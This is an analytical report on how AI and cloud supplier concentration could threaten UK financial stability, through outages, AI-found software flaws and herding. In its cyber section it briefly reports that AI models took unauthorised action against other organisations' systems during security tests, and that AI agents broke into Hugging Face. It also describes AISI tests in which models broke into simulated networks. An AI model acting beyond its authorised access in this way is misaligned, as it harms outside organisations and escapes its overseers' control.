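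Some good evidence supports this view. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, launched its models publicly in late 2024 and early 2025. About a year later, 15% of the financial firms in the Cambridge survey were using them, more than used Amazon's. Meta, whose Llama models are also open-weight, supplied models to 20% of firms, though some firms will have used both developers' models. The average firm already used more than one provider, so many have some experience with an alternative.

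Traditional firms have moved more slowly, with only 10% using DeepSeek. Among European firms, 11% used it. A bank that uses OpenAI for coding and Google for customer service may have no backup for either, whereas Monzo has a second cloud as a backup.

In the UK, the top three model providers' share more than doubled between 2022 and 2024, even though many new models came out in that period.

A likely reason is that firms began to buy a different kind of product. Dozens of specialist companies can supply a fraud or credit model, but only a few companies can afford to build a leading foundation model. Foundation models made up 17% of UK firms' AI uses in 2024. In 2026, generative AI, which produces text, images or code and mostly runs on foundation models, made up 56% of reported systems. The two categories are not identical, but the shift is large. This shift could raise concentration even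 while foundation model companies compete fiercely.

The economists from the Bank for International Settlements gave reasons to expect this concentration to last. Developers must spend heavily on a model before it earns anything, and a provider's cost per customer falls as it grows. Companies that supply several parts of the technology, such as Google with its cloud services and AI models, have a further advantage. Competition may change which companies lead without greatly increasing their number.

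Even a real increase in the number of model providers might not do much to reduce the risk from cloud concentration. If competition gave each of the ten banks in the earlier example a different model provider, the top three providers' share would fall from 60% to 30%, and a failure at any one provider would stop only one bank. But if eight of the ten providers ran on the same cloud, an outage there would still stop eight banks.

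Open-weight models help with this only if a firm runs them outside the main clouds. Some firms could do so, since 35% of traditional firms in the Cambridge survey had at least some of their AI infrastructure on their own premises or in a local cloud.

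## How trouble at one supplier disrupts many firms

If eight banks run systems on the same cloud and it stops working at 8 a.m. on a weekday, all eight lose those systems at once. The damage depends on what the systems do, how long the banks can manage without them, and who is waiting for the banks to pay them.

### From a stopped service to a cash shortage

A cloud provider may contain a fault before customers notice. Large providers group their data centres into regions and try to keep a fault in one from reaching the others. A bank that keeps a working copy of its systems in a second region can switch to it if the first fails. But a second copy costs money, and it doesn't help if both regions run the same faulty software.

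If the provider can't contain the fault, the banks lose a function. Losing the mobile app is a nuisance, but customers may still be able to pay by card. Losing the fraud check is worse, though a bank can fall back on simpler rules run on its own machines and accept a little more fraud that day. Operational resilience is a firm's ability to keep its important services running, or restore them in time, when something breaks. It depends heavily on preparing and testing such fallbacks beforehand.

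A bank can also reduce the harm while a service is down. The Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* describes a 2022 exercise in which corrupted data disrupted a UK retail payments scheme. One lesson was that, as well as finding another way to send the payments, banks should plan ways to help customers, such as giving them credit so they can keep buying things.

A payment that goes out a few hours late often does little damage, but one that misses its due date can put the payer in default and leave the recipient short of money. The FPC has therefore set an "impact tolerance" for critical payments, which requires firms to be able to make them on the intended date even during severe but plausible disruption. Liz Oakes, a member of the committee, described the requirement at a London banking summit in 2026.

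A bank that can send only some of its payments has to choose which ones to send. In 2024 the Bank of England tested what would happen if firms lost their connection to the system that settles trades in government debt. The FCA then confirmed that its principle of treating customers fairly doesn't stop firms from prioritising the payments that matter most to financial stability.

If payments are late enough, other firms run short of cash. Suppose a fund expects £50 million from one of the eight banks at noon and has to meet a margin call (a demand for cash or collateral to cover losses on a trade) at two o'clock. If the £50 million doesn't arrive, the fund has to use its reserves, borrow or sell assets. If many funds sell at once, prices fall and cause more margin calls. Firms with enough spare cash can stop the problem spreading, and the central bank can lend to banks that don't have enough.

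The effect on confidence is harder to predict. People run on a bank because those who withdraw late may not get their money. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2020), in *Cyber Risk and the U.S. Financial System*, pointed out that this incentive weakens when a bank's systems are down, because nobody can withdraw. But customers may still withdraw from parts of the bank that work, or from other banks that they wrongly think are affected. The authorities can reduce this confusion by quickly announcing which banks have a problem.

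Attempts to contain the trouble can also spread it. In March 2020 Finastra, which supplies payment services to banks, disconnected its servers in response to an apparent ransomware attack, and some of its customers lost access to payments. According to the Bank of England's minutes for February 2026, members of the AI Consortium saw a similar danger in kill switches for AI, because switching off a malfunctioning system could block payments across the financial system if they passed through it.

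### The arithmetic of common failure

Cloud providers can fairly argue that banks would have more outages if they ran everything themselves. But sharing a supplier also makes it more likely that many banks will have an outage at once. A simple example shows how both can be true.

If ten banks have separate systems that fail independently, and each is down one day in a hundred, the chance that five particular banks are down on a given day while the other five are working is 0.01⁵ × 0.99⁵. There are 252 ways to choose five banks out of ten, so the chance that exactly five are down is 252 times as large, or about 2.4 in 100 million. The chance that at least five are down is almost the same.

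Now move all ten banks to one supplier that is ten times more reliable, and assume that they fail only when it does.

| | Ten separate systems | One shared supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given bank is down on a given day | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Days down per bank per year | 3.65 | 0.365 |
| Days per year with at least one bank down | About 35 | 0.365 |
| How often five or more banks are down together | Once in about 113,000 years | Once in about 2.7 years |

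With a shared supplier, each bank has 90% fewer outages, but a day with at least half the banks down is about 41,000 times as likely. To match separate systems on that second measure, the supplier could fail on only one day in 41 million, which better engineering can't realistically achieve.

Whether the move is worthwhile depends on how much worse a joint failure is. The ten banks lose a combined 36.5 days a year with separate systems and 3.65 with the shared supplier, so the shared supplier does less harm on average unless ten banks failing on the same day is more than ten times as bad as ten banks failing on ten different days. That is probably not true of customer annoyance or IT overtime, but it could be true of payments, because customers may have no working bank to turn to.

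A bank deciding for itself has little reason to weigh this, because its own outages fall by 90% while other people bear much of the extra harm from its failing at the same time as nine other banks. Eisenbach and colleagues noted that each customer of a shared supplier also has less incentive to check on it, since the others might do so. They also thought a specialist supplier could be safer for small banks than anything those banks could build alone.

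The record of banks' own systems supports the cloud providers. In February 2025 the Treasury Committee asked nine banks and building societies how often their IT had failed over the previous two years (Regulation Tomorrow, *Treasury Committee letter to bank and building society CEOs*, 2025). Their answers, published that March, added up to at least 803 hours of outages. That is about 89 hours each, or 0.5% of the time, so the example's one day in a hundred is pessimistic but not absurd. An analysis in Retail Banker International attributed failures at Barclays, HSBC and other banks in early 2025 to the capacity limits of old systems.

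The example overstates the contrast between separate and shared systems, because banks that run their own computers still share electricity, telecoms and software. If a common cause stopped all ten banks on just one day in 10,000, a joint failure would be about 4,000 times more likely than the table shows for separate systems. Moving to the shared supplier would then make it only about ten times more likely. Banks on a cloud can also break their own software, and a cloud outage rarely stops every customer, since customers use different regions and services.

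If ten banks are split evenly between two suppliers, an outage at either supplier can take down five of them. Outages affecting at least five banks are therefore twice as common as with a single supplier, happening about once every 16 months. But all ten banks fail only if both suppliers go down on the same day, which would happen about once in 2,700 years. Whether the split is a good idea depends on whether the public can manage with five banks for a day.

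### What happened in past outages

Separate systems can fail together when they share a supplier. On 19 July 2024, the US security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed its customers' Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines had already crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. The Bank's Nathanaël Benjamin told the Treasury Committee in July 2026 that updates are a risky moment for any system.

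Airlines and hospitals had a much worse day than UK finance. The London Stock Exchange's company news service had problems, but share trading continued.

The day before, a less famous failure at an outside supplier came closer to the core of the financial system. It delayed large payments through CHAPS, the system UK banks use for urgent and high-value transfers, including house purchases. The service recovered the same day. The delay was frustrating for homebuyers waiting for their keys, but it caused banks much less trouble than an overnight delay would have.

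The AWS outage on 20 October 2025 began at about 8 a.m. UK time. IBTimes UK's *AWS Outage Affects Major UK Banks* traced it to database and DNS faults in the US. DNS is the internet's address book. Amazon later explained that two automated processes had clashed while updating it and left the entry for a database service blank, so programs that needed the service couldn't find it.

The Amazon server outage disrupted more than 1,000 companies worldwide, according to *UK govt pressed on safeguards for financial firms after Amazon server outage* (Gerace, 2025). In the UK, IET's *MPs question resilience of UK banking systems after AWS failure* reported that it hit Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland, which restored their services after several hours. Computer Weekly noted that it also affected HMRC, the UK tax authority, although the failed data centres were in the US. A bank can be exposed in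 this way even if its main systems are in the UK, for instance if one program it uses has to look up data held abroad.

Estimates of how many UK bank customers the outage affected vary widely. Retail Banker International put it at up to 25% of consumers. The Independent's *MPs question why key parts of IT infrastructure is hosted abroad* cited 6,925 reports to Downdetector, a website where people report service failures. The 25% is an upper limit, and many of those people may not have tried to use their bank that morning. The Downdetector figure is far too low, because most people whose banking app fails don't report it there. Neither figure measures how many payments failed.

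Lloyds, Halifax and Bank of Scotland all belong to Lloyds Banking Group, so for UK high street banking the outage was closer to a failure at one very large bank than to the ten-bank case. It still matters because, according to Regulation Tomorrow's summary, the Bank of England thinks an outage at one firm isn't necessarily a risk to financial stability, but one at a systemically important firm or at several firms at once could be.

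The outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft that the FPC cited in November 2026 didn't cause a financial crisis either. In the earlier cases, the most obvious reason is that the disruption was short. Customers whose app failed in the morning could often pay in the afternoon, so few firms would have had to borrow or sell assets because payments hadn't arrived. People also learned quickly that the cause was a technical fault, so they had little reason to doubt that their bank was solvent.

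The systems that connect financial firms also kept working. In the Bank of England's (2026) annual report on market infrastructure, which covers June 2025 to February 2026, deputy governor Sarah Breeden wrote that payment systems, clearing houses and similar bodies had supported markets "without disruption". She was discussing volatile markets and geopolitical tension, so this is only indirect evidence about the AWS outage, but her statement would be hard to reconcile with a serious settlement failure that October.

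These outages don't show that the next one will be harmless. If one major supplier outage in ten turned into a crisis, there would still be about a two-in-three chance of four in a row passing without a crisis. The outages also came at fairly convenient times. A cloud failure in a week like those in spring 2026, when hedge funds were selling gilts and margin calls were high, would have hit firms that needed their money the same day.

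### How far missed payments could spread

Eisenbach and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York tried to measure what happens when a bank stops sending money. They used 2018 payments on Fedwire, the US system for large transfers, which carried about $2.8 trillion a day. For each day, they assumed that a cyber attack had left one of the five most active banks able to receive payments but not send them. The bank then becomes a "liquidity black hole", taking in cash that other banks expected to get back.

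The economists then recalculated how much cash each of the other banks would have had at the end of the day. They counted a bank as impaired if that amount was more than two standard deviations below its recent average, an unusually large drop. On average, 6% of banks were impaired, but these tended to be large banks and held 38% of the assets of all banks other than the one under attack. In the journal version, *Cyber risk and the US financial system*, Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2022) put the average at 31% of the network.

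Banks that notice the missing money might protect themselves by stopping payments to others. The 2020 paper assumed that a bank would do this once its net outflow exceeded its highest level on any other day that year. This hoarding only slightly increased the number of impaired banks. But the banks that were not attacked held back payments worth about three-quarters of US daily GDP, even though their computers worked and they could still have paid.

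The most relevant scenario for cloud computing starts at a service provider. Eisenbach and colleagues used regulators' lists of customers to find a data and systems company that served several large and medium-sized banks, then assumed that none of those customers could send payments. This impaired banks holding an average of 60% of assets. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 38%, because it seems to include the provider's own customers, while the 38% excludes the attacked bank. The scenario still shows that a supplier can link banks that have few financial ties to one another.

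Groups of small banks could also disrupt a major bank. On 23 of the 250 days in the data, the economists found a group of US banks, each with less than $10 billion in assets, whose failure to pay would impair one of the five most active banks. These groups contained 24 banks on average. The economists chose the banks to do the most damage, so an ordinary outage would be less likely to hit such a combination. But the result supports the Bank of England's worry about smaller shared suppliers, whose customers may each look unimportant.

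The total shortfall across the system grew as the disruption continued, averaging $122 billion on the first day and reaching $1 trillion by the fifth.

The model describes a much worse event than the AWS outage. It assumes that a bank sends no payments for a whole day and that the authorities do not respond. An impaired bank in the model has an unusually low cash balance, which is far from insolvency. Real banks could borrow, and central banks have lent heavily in similar conditions. The attacks of 11 September 2001 disrupted payments between banks by damaging their buildings and communications in lower Manhattan, and the Federal Reserve lent banks about $45 billion the next day.

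The percentages also come from US banks in 2018, so they can't be applied to the UK. But in the UK too, the length of an outage and how other banks react to it can matter as much as the number of banks it hits directly. The FPC's insistence on same-day payment therefore looks sensible.

The Bank is now testing how UK firms would respond to a cloud failure. It runs two exercises every two years: SIMEX, a simulation in which about 40 important firms and market bodies respond to an emergency as it unfolds, and CORST, a desk-based stress test in which firms report what they would do. The 2024 simulation covered an infrastructure failure that would require a total shutdown of the financial sector, according to the Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024). In 2026 both exercises use a global disruption at a cloud provider. The CORST findings are due in summer 2027 and should show more clearly which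 UK payments would stop and for how long.

### When a government withdraws a model

A government can also force a supplier to withdraw a service that is working normally. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models were unavailable for 19 days, whereas the AWS outage stopped Lloyds for several hours.

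The effect on a UK bank of losing a model like this depends on what the bank uses it for. Staff who use it to summarise documents can switch to an older Anthropic model the same day and may barely notice the difference. A team that uses it to find flaws in the bank's software loses one of its best tools, possibly while attackers are using a similar one. If the model reads loan applications, staff may have to read them themselves until the bank has tested a replacement.

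Buying the same model through two clouds protects a bank if one cloud fails, but not if the developer has to withdraw the model from both. A backup model from a second US developer could be subject to a similar order. Lawfare reported that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. An open-weight model that the bank already runs on its own machines would be a better backup.

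Banks may also not know when a disruption will end. During an outage, the supplier's engineers work to restore the service and can usually give some idea of their progress. After a government order, they may have nothing to repair, and the wait depends on officials and lawyers. Banks then have to guess whether the model will return soon enough to wait for it, or whether to start the expensive work of replacing it.

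The withdrawal happened while the Bank of England was finishing its July report, which the FPC finalised on 26 June, two weeks into the ban. The Bank's scenario for trouble at shared suppliers included precautionary shutdowns but not government orders, which would have much the same immediate effect on a bank.

The withdrawal of a frontier model is still less likely to stop payments than a cloud failure. Firms make limited use of such models in systemically important work, and a bank that loses one can normally keep using its other computer systems. The danger would grow if banks let AI agents run payments or handle cash and cut the staff who could take over.

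### Errors that spread unseen

The AI Consortium's workshop on contagion, meaning the spread of trouble between firms, drew attention to failures that, unlike outages, can go unnoticed for a long time. According to the Bank of England's minutes for June 2026, the group distinguished fast contagion, which could unfold within minutes of an outage at a provider, from slow contagion, in which similar errors build up gradually at many firms. Slow contagion might become visible only when someone compares the firms.

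Suppose ten banks use the same model to read payslips in loan applications, and an update makes it slightly overestimate some people's incomes, so the banks lend a little too much. Each bank would normally expect about 100 of these borrowers to default in a year, give or take about ten by chance. The fault raises that to 110, which doesn't give any single bank much reason to suspect the model. But across all ten banks there are 1,100 defaults instead of 1,000, and chance would usually move the total by only about 32, so someone with all ten banks' figures would have good reason to investigate.

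A weak economy could also raise defaults, so the investigator would want to compare the ten banks with others that lend to similar people but use a different model. If only the ten banks have extra defaults, the model is much more likely to be the cause.

Unlike an outage, an error like this won't set off any alarms, because the service stays online. A backup supplier is no help until someone notices the fault, and by then the bank may have a year of bad loans on its books, which switching models won't undo.

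The workshop concluded that effective testing might have to cover several firms together. Participants wanted supervisors to ask whether each firm could use AI systems safely, and also whether the wider system could observe, test and contain what those systems do. Another of the consortium's workshops suggested that firms could voluntarily report their systems' outputs. Members also proposed more standardised reports of AI incidents, so that banks could learn from one another's mistakes.

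Some members doubted that AI created a new kind of risk in markets, where firms have used automated trading for years. Others replied that AI systems can operate on a larger scale and are less predictable than traditional programs, which always give the same output for the same input. Members cautioned against forecasting particular outcomes and preferred simulations that explore how things might go wrong. The minutes report no actual case of slow contagion, but this offers little reassurance because such a case would probably not have come to light unless someone had compared it across firms.

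At the February meeting, members of the workshop on novel AI uses warned that failures could be correlated within and between firms even where the underlying models differed, because the systems might share other dependencies. For instance, two banks with different models could both rely on the same company's income data and make the same mistake when the data was wrong.

Supplier concentration also makes gradual errors harder to find. If ten out of fifty banks use a faulty model, their results can be compared with those of the other forty. If all fifty use it, their results will agree, and the error can look like a change in the economy.

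## How AI-found software flaws can disrupt many firms at once

Large programs usually contain unnoticed mistakes, some of which would let an outsider read private data or take over a computer. Finding these flaws used to take scarce experts a long time, which held back attackers as well as defenders. Frontier AI models now do much of this work far faster. The Bank of England called the resulting cyber risk its most immediate concern about frontier AI. Banks, insurers and their suppliers run much of the same software, so a single flaw can expose all of them.

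### Why a fix can cause an outage

Suppose forty UK banks and insurers use the same free software library for encrypted connections, and it has a flaw that an AI model can find. If defenders find it first, the library's maintainers publish a patch, and each firm or its supplier installs it. If attackers find it first, they can use it against any of the firms that haven't yet installed a patch.

By convention, whoever finds a flaw keeps the details private for 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if one comes out within that time, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). This delay gives users time to update, but it protects them less if an attacker's AI can find the same flaw independently.

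Before a bank installs a patch on its live systems, staff have to check that the flaw is real, work out which systems contain it, decide how urgent it is and test the patch. Old technology and slow approval procedures make this harder.

The testing matters because a patch changes working software. For example, the new version of the library might reject a type of connection that a bank's older payments program still uses, which would stop payments even though nobody had attacked the bank.

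If, for illustration, one patch in 500 causes an outage, a bank that installs 100 patches a month would have an outage about every five months. If it had to install 400 a month, it would have one about every 38 days, or every 19 days if rushed testing also doubled the failure rate. The number of patches therefore matters as well as their quality. UK Finance (2026) warned its members that faster patching could bring "change fatigue" and leave too little time for testing.

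In *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, Bailey (2026) told the Treasury Committee's chair that this extra work could become a systemic risk even if nobody used AI maliciously. The FPC had reached the same view in June.

A bad patch can disrupt more firms when a shared supplier installs it. If the supplier updates all forty firms at once, the patch disrupts them all, as happened to CrowdStrike's customers in 2024. When firms install the patch themselves, the first few to have problems can warn the others. A supplier can get a similar warning by updating a few customers first, but the rest then stay exposed to the original flaw for longer, and AI makes that delay more dangerous.

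Sharing a supplier can also help, because a good one can fix a flaw for all its customers at once, including small firms that might have taken months to fix it themselves.

### The flood of newly found flaws

By 22 May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview model had found 23,019 candidate flaws in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse. The Bank of England cited this figure in its July report. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any suspected flaw that a model reports before anyone has checked it.

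By then, people, mostly from independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of the candidate flaws the model considered serious. They found that 91% were real, but only 62% were as serious as the model had estimated. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the software's maintainers, including 1,129 that it passed on without this check.

Anthropic (2026) has since updated its figures, which now include flaws found by its other models.

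| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known fixes | 75 (serious flaws only) | 629 |

Between those dates Anthropic reported about 650 flaws a month, but by November it knew of only 629 fixes in total. The real backlog is smaller than this suggests, because some reports are false alarms and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Still, some maintainers had asked Anthropic in May to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. A fix also protects a bank only after someone installs it.

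Companies can fix flaws much faster when they control the code. Customers of Anthropic's code-scanning tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Anthropic said they were faster than open-source projects largely because they were fixing their own software, while those projects usually rely on volunteers. The slowest repairs may therefore be in software that many firms share.

The Firefox web browser shows how many flaws a well-staffed open-source project can fix in a short time. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*, Firefox developers fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. AI models found roughly four-fifths of the flaws fixed that April. More than 100 people contributed code, and Mozilla described people working long days over several months.

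Mozilla's figure of 423 is more reliable than Anthropic's 23,019 because it counts completed fixes. But Firefox has several layers of defence, so an attacker usually needs to combine several flaws to break in, and Mozilla doesn't normally test whether each flaw would be usable in practice. The figure therefore doesn't show how many ways there were to break into the browser.

As a result of this work, firms that buy software receive a growing number of updates. Palo Alto Networks, a US security company, covered 26 publicly recorded vulnerabilities in its May 2026 update, compared with fewer than five in a usual month. A bank that uses its products had several times as many fixes as usual to deal with from this one supplier.

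### Tests of AI attackers

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 two kinds of test, one of which consists of separate technical problems. GPT-5.5 solved a difficult problem in 10 minutes and 22 seconds. The Bank of England compared this with about 12 hours for a human expert.

The other kind is a "cyber range", a simulated company network that the model has to break into through a long series of steps. AISI had two of these. The latest models completed both, and no earlier model had completed either. Completing a range was a bigger advance than solving a single problem quickly, because the model had to plan and recover from its mistakes.

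The simulated networks were small and had no active defenders, whereas a real bank has staff and software that can stop an attack partway through. But AISI thought its tests might understate what the models could do at their best.

Later incidents provided some evidence beyond simulations. Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*, reported that models had taken unauthorised action against other organisations' systems during security tests at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI itself. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The breach showed that AI agents could get into a real company's systems, but it is weaker evidence about banks, whose defences may be stronger.

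By the end of September, the Bank thought such incidents had made it more important for firms to prepare, according to Al Bayan's *«المركزي البريطاني»: قدرة الذكاء الاصطناعي على التصرف باستقلالية تزيد من المخاطر المالية* (2026). Ingham's *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (2026) reported that Bailey also called for rigorous testing of frontier models.

It is harder to establish whether any attack since July has hit several financial firms together. In November, the FPC cited outages at Google Cloud and Microsoft as recent examples of one provider's problems affecting many firms. If attackers had caused a prominent case in UK finance by then, the committee would probably have mentioned it. A less visible attack is still possible, because firms have good reasons not to publicise attacks and supervisors keep much of what they learn about individual firms confidential.

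### What decides between the Bank's three scenarios

The Bank thought the balance between attackers and defenders would depend on how much further the models improve, how quickly attackers get hold of them, and how quickly firms speed up their repairs.

Improvements in AI could help attackers or defenders. Attackers have an advantage because they need only one flaw that defenders have missed, while defenders have to deal with all the serious ones, including those in their suppliers' software. A model that is better at finding flaws but no better at testing patches would therefore tend to help attackers more.

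In July, defenders had better access to the most powerful models because developers still restricted them to trusted partners. Bailey wrote then that people seemed to have used the models mainly for defence. The Bank expected this advantage to be temporary because safeguards are imperfect, the cost of running models is falling, and open-weight models are not far behind. The Bank cited a lag of four to eight months. Mythos appeared in April 2026, so if that lag holds, an open-weight model with similar abilities would arrive between August and December. Attackers may not need to wait for an equally capable model, since a slightly weaker one that is cheap to run could already be dangerous.

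Firms have most control over how quickly they make their own repairs. The FCA, the Bank and the Treasury issued a joint statement about this on 15 May 2026 (Regulation Tomorrow, *BoE, FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models*, 2026). They told firms to make sure their boards understand the risk, to find and fix flaws faster, to manage risks from suppliers and open-source software, to limit what an intruder could reach, and to be able to recover quickly.

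The authorities wrote that the statement was "not intended to introduce new expectations", so its main effect was to make existing ones more urgent. They said firms should patch faster while limiting the risks of doing so, but didn't specify how much testing a firm could skip in an emergency. The statement was addressed to financial firms, but they often have to wait for a supplier or a volunteer to write the patch.

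The Bank combined the three factors into three scenarios.

**Defenders stay ahead.** In this scenario, models don't become much better at attacking, attackers don't get them quickly, and firms adapt in time. The number of unfixed flaws stays roughly stable. Firms still have to patch continuously, so patches cause outages at some of them, and firms may come to depend on a few AI companies for defence. Attacks on other businesses could make it harder for them to repay loans, but not enough to do much damage to banks.

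**Disruption spreads through shared suppliers.** In this scenario, AI models improve but still can't reliably break into well-defended targets by themselves. The largest firms and suppliers adapt, while smaller ones lag behind. Suppose a company runs the computer systems of thirty small insurers and finds signs of a break-in at one of them. If it shuts everything down while it investigates, all thirty lose their systems, although the attacker may have reached only one. Supplier concentration matters most in this scenario because large firms' own defences don't protect them from a weak supplier.

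Unfixed flaws could pile up if AI models become much better at attacking software, attackers get those models quickly, and firms don't keep up. Attackers can then use the same flaw at several firms or suppliers at once, and firms may have to install patches before testing them properly. A supplier can't help hundreds of affected customers on the same day. The disruption could reach payments, trading and the settlement of trades, and people might lose confidence in the financial system if nobody could quickly tell how bad the damage was.

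The evidence since July fits the second scenario best. Mozilla and large software companies are fixing far more flaws than before, while many smaller projects have not kept up. Anthropic's growing list of unfixed flaws is also a warning sign of the third scenario, but its totals don't show how many are in software that UK financial firms use.

### Depending on AI companies for defence

By July, firms had already begun to rely on AI companies in the way the Bank's best-case scenario describes. Bailey wrote that many regulated firms were using the latest AI models available to them to strengthen their defences. Anthropic had given about 50 partners early access to Mythos Preview, including at least one bank, which used it to help stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

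Losing an AI model for a day would usually do little harm to a bank that uses it to look for flaws, since the search can wait. The loss would be much more serious while hundreds of firms were rushing to fix the same flaw, because all the model's customers would lose it at once. An order like the one that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June could cause such a loss without any technical fault.

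Firms that use the same model may also miss the same flaws. If ten banks check their software with one model and it overlooks a flaw in a program they all use, all ten may wrongly believe they are safe. An attacker with a different model might find the flaw. Using a second developer's model as well reduces this risk, although both models may still miss some of the same flaws.

This kind of dependence is probably easier to reduce than dependence on a cloud provider. A firm that uses AI to find flaws needs a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions and checks its results. Mozilla built its own and then found it trivial to switch models. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI*, part of the material for an information-sharing forum, gives firms practical advice on designing harnesses for cyber defence.

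A firm with its own harness still needs another good model to switch to, and permission to use it. By restricting access to their strongest models, developers partly decide which banks can have the best defences. Small firms are at a particular disadvantage because they have fewer specialists to build a harness or deal with the flaws it finds.

### Could software end up safer?

Anthropic argues that the danger is temporary. Models currently find flaws faster than people can fix them, but eventually developers will use the same models to catch most flaws before they release their software. Hacking would then become much less common.

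Anthropic sells these models, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument for it is good. A program contains a limited number of flaws, and when its developers fix one properly, attackers can no longer use it against anyone who installs the update. Mozilla's developers fixed flaws that had been in Firefox for 15 or 20 years. They also saw the models repeatedly try a type of attack that an earlier change to the browser's design had blocked. Better design can therefore prevent a whole group of attacks without anyone finding each flaw.

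Defenders can also check new code before anyone else sees it. Mozilla plans to scan each change to Firefox as its developers add it. If this works, attackers will have fewer flaws left to find, however good their models become.

The argument is weaker for banks than for browsers. Firefox has a large paid staff and can send updates directly to its users. A bank may depend on a program whose maker has gone out of business, or on an old system that nobody dares to change. AI may find flaws in these systems that no one will fix, and the bank then has to isolate or replace the systems. Developers also keep writing new code, which can introduce more flaws.

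Software could therefore become safer over several years while financial firms have more outages in the meantime. The length of that period matters a great deal for financial stability, but it is hard to judge from the number of flaws found, because a high number could mean either that software is very insecure or that defenders are good at finding flaws.

Repair times are more informative. If UK firms usually install a patch within five days, they are ahead of attackers who usually need ten days to start using the flaw, but behind attackers who need only two, even if the firms are patching faster than they did last year. Supervisors would also need to know how many outages the patches caused, because a bank could meet a five-day target by testing patches less.

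Repeated scans of the same software would help settle the longer-term question. If Mozilla keeps searching equally hard with better models and finds fewer serious flaws each month, Firefox is probably running out of them. Mozilla wrote in its account of the April fixes that it had not yet reached that point.

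## How similar AI models could make firms trade alike

Shared AI could lead many trading firms to make the same trade at the same time, which economists call herding. Unlike an outage or a software flaw, herding could cause trouble even when every system works as designed. The theory is older than today's AI models, and two of the best-studied examples involved no advanced AI.

### Why many firms might sell at once

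Suppose fifty investment firms use the same AI model. If it misreads a speech by the Bank of England's governor as a hint of higher interest rates, all fifty firms get the same wrong answer and may sell gilts on the same morning.

Firms may also use different models that were trained on similar data. *Deep learning model fragility and implications for financial stability and regulation*, a paper on the Bank's website, compared models that were trained on the same data and differed only in minor settings. Their predictions were similar, but the explanations for those predictions differed. A supervisor who looked only at the explanations might therefore think firms' models were more varied than they were.

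Firms can also trade alike because they react to the same news. If the government announces much more borrowing than investors expected, gilts are worth less, so fifty firms with nothing else in common will sensibly sell, and the price ought to fall.

AI systems could also trade alike by copying one another without communicating, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides from the London School of Economics (Danielsson, 2026). If one system sells and the price drops, the others may treat the drop as information and sell too.

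Relying on a few suppliers makes some of these causes worse than others.

| Cause | Effect of supplier concentration |
|---|---|
| Same model | Makes it worse directly, because more firms get the same answer |
| Different models, similar data | Makes it worse if firms buy data from the same few companies |
| Same news | Little effect |
| Copying | Indirect effect, if firms' models interpret a price fall in the same way |

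Financial data comes from a small group of companies, including Bloomberg, LSEG and S&P, according to Danielsson, who also points out that open-weight models learn from much the same data as closed ones. A firm that switches to an open-weight model may therefore still make predictions similar to those of firms using closed models.

Herding is different from trading programs learning to keep prices high together. At a conference in May 2026, the finance professor Thierry Foucault described an experiment in which self-learning algorithms set prices for an asset. They tended to settle on uncompetitive prices, although nobody had programmed them to, according to the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026). Customers then get a slightly worse deal on every trade, but prices can stay steady. Herding, by contrast, makes prices swing and can cause heavy losses for the firms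 themselves. Programs can learn to overcharge even if they don't share a supplier, because they adapt to one another's prices.

### Why a little similarity matters

A standard formula shows how similar decisions add up. Suppose n firms each decide how much to buy or sell. The standard deviation of one firm's decision, σ, measures how much it typically varies, and σ² is its variance. The correlation between any two firms' decisions, ρ, is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. If σ and ρ are the same throughout, the variance of the firms' average decision is:

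σ²[(1 − ρ)/n + ρ]

With 100 firms and no correlation, the variance of the average is σ²/100, so the average typically swings by only 0.1σ because most purchases and sales cancel out. With a correlation of 0.3, the variance is 0.307σ² and the average swings by about 0.55σ, over five times as much. If each firm's trades typically vary by £10 million, the swing in their combined trades rises from about £100 million to about £554 million.

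The effect is so large because 100 firms form 4,950 pairs. Even if the firms in each pair are only weakly linked, those links add up to far more than the firms' separate variations.

Adding more firms hardly reduces the swing when they are correlated. With 1,000 firms, the swing falls to about 0.03σ if they are uncorrelated, but stays at about 0.55σ if the correlation is 0.3. At that correlation, even a very large market swings as much as one with three or four independent firms.

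The formula can also show how much extra suppliers would help. Suppose 100 firms are split evenly among AI model providers, and the decisions of any two firms with the same provider have a correlation of 0.6. The table shows the typical swing in the average decision across all 100 firms.

| Correlation between firms with different providers | Two providers | Ten providers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55σ | 0.25σ |
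| 0.2 | 0.64σ | 0.49σ |

Going from two providers to ten cuts the swing by more than half if different providers' models are unrelated, but by less than a quarter if similar data gives those models a correlation of 0.2. More competition between model providers may therefore reduce herding less than one would expect from the number of providers.

These correlations are illustrations, and a high one isn't always bad, because firms' trades should be correlated on the day of important news. The danger comes from shared mistakes and from selling that continues after prices have properly adjusted to the news.

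### How selling forces more selling

Firms selling at the same time can start the same loop as missed payments. Prices fall, firms that borrowed face margin calls, and those without enough spare cash have to sell, which pushes prices down further.

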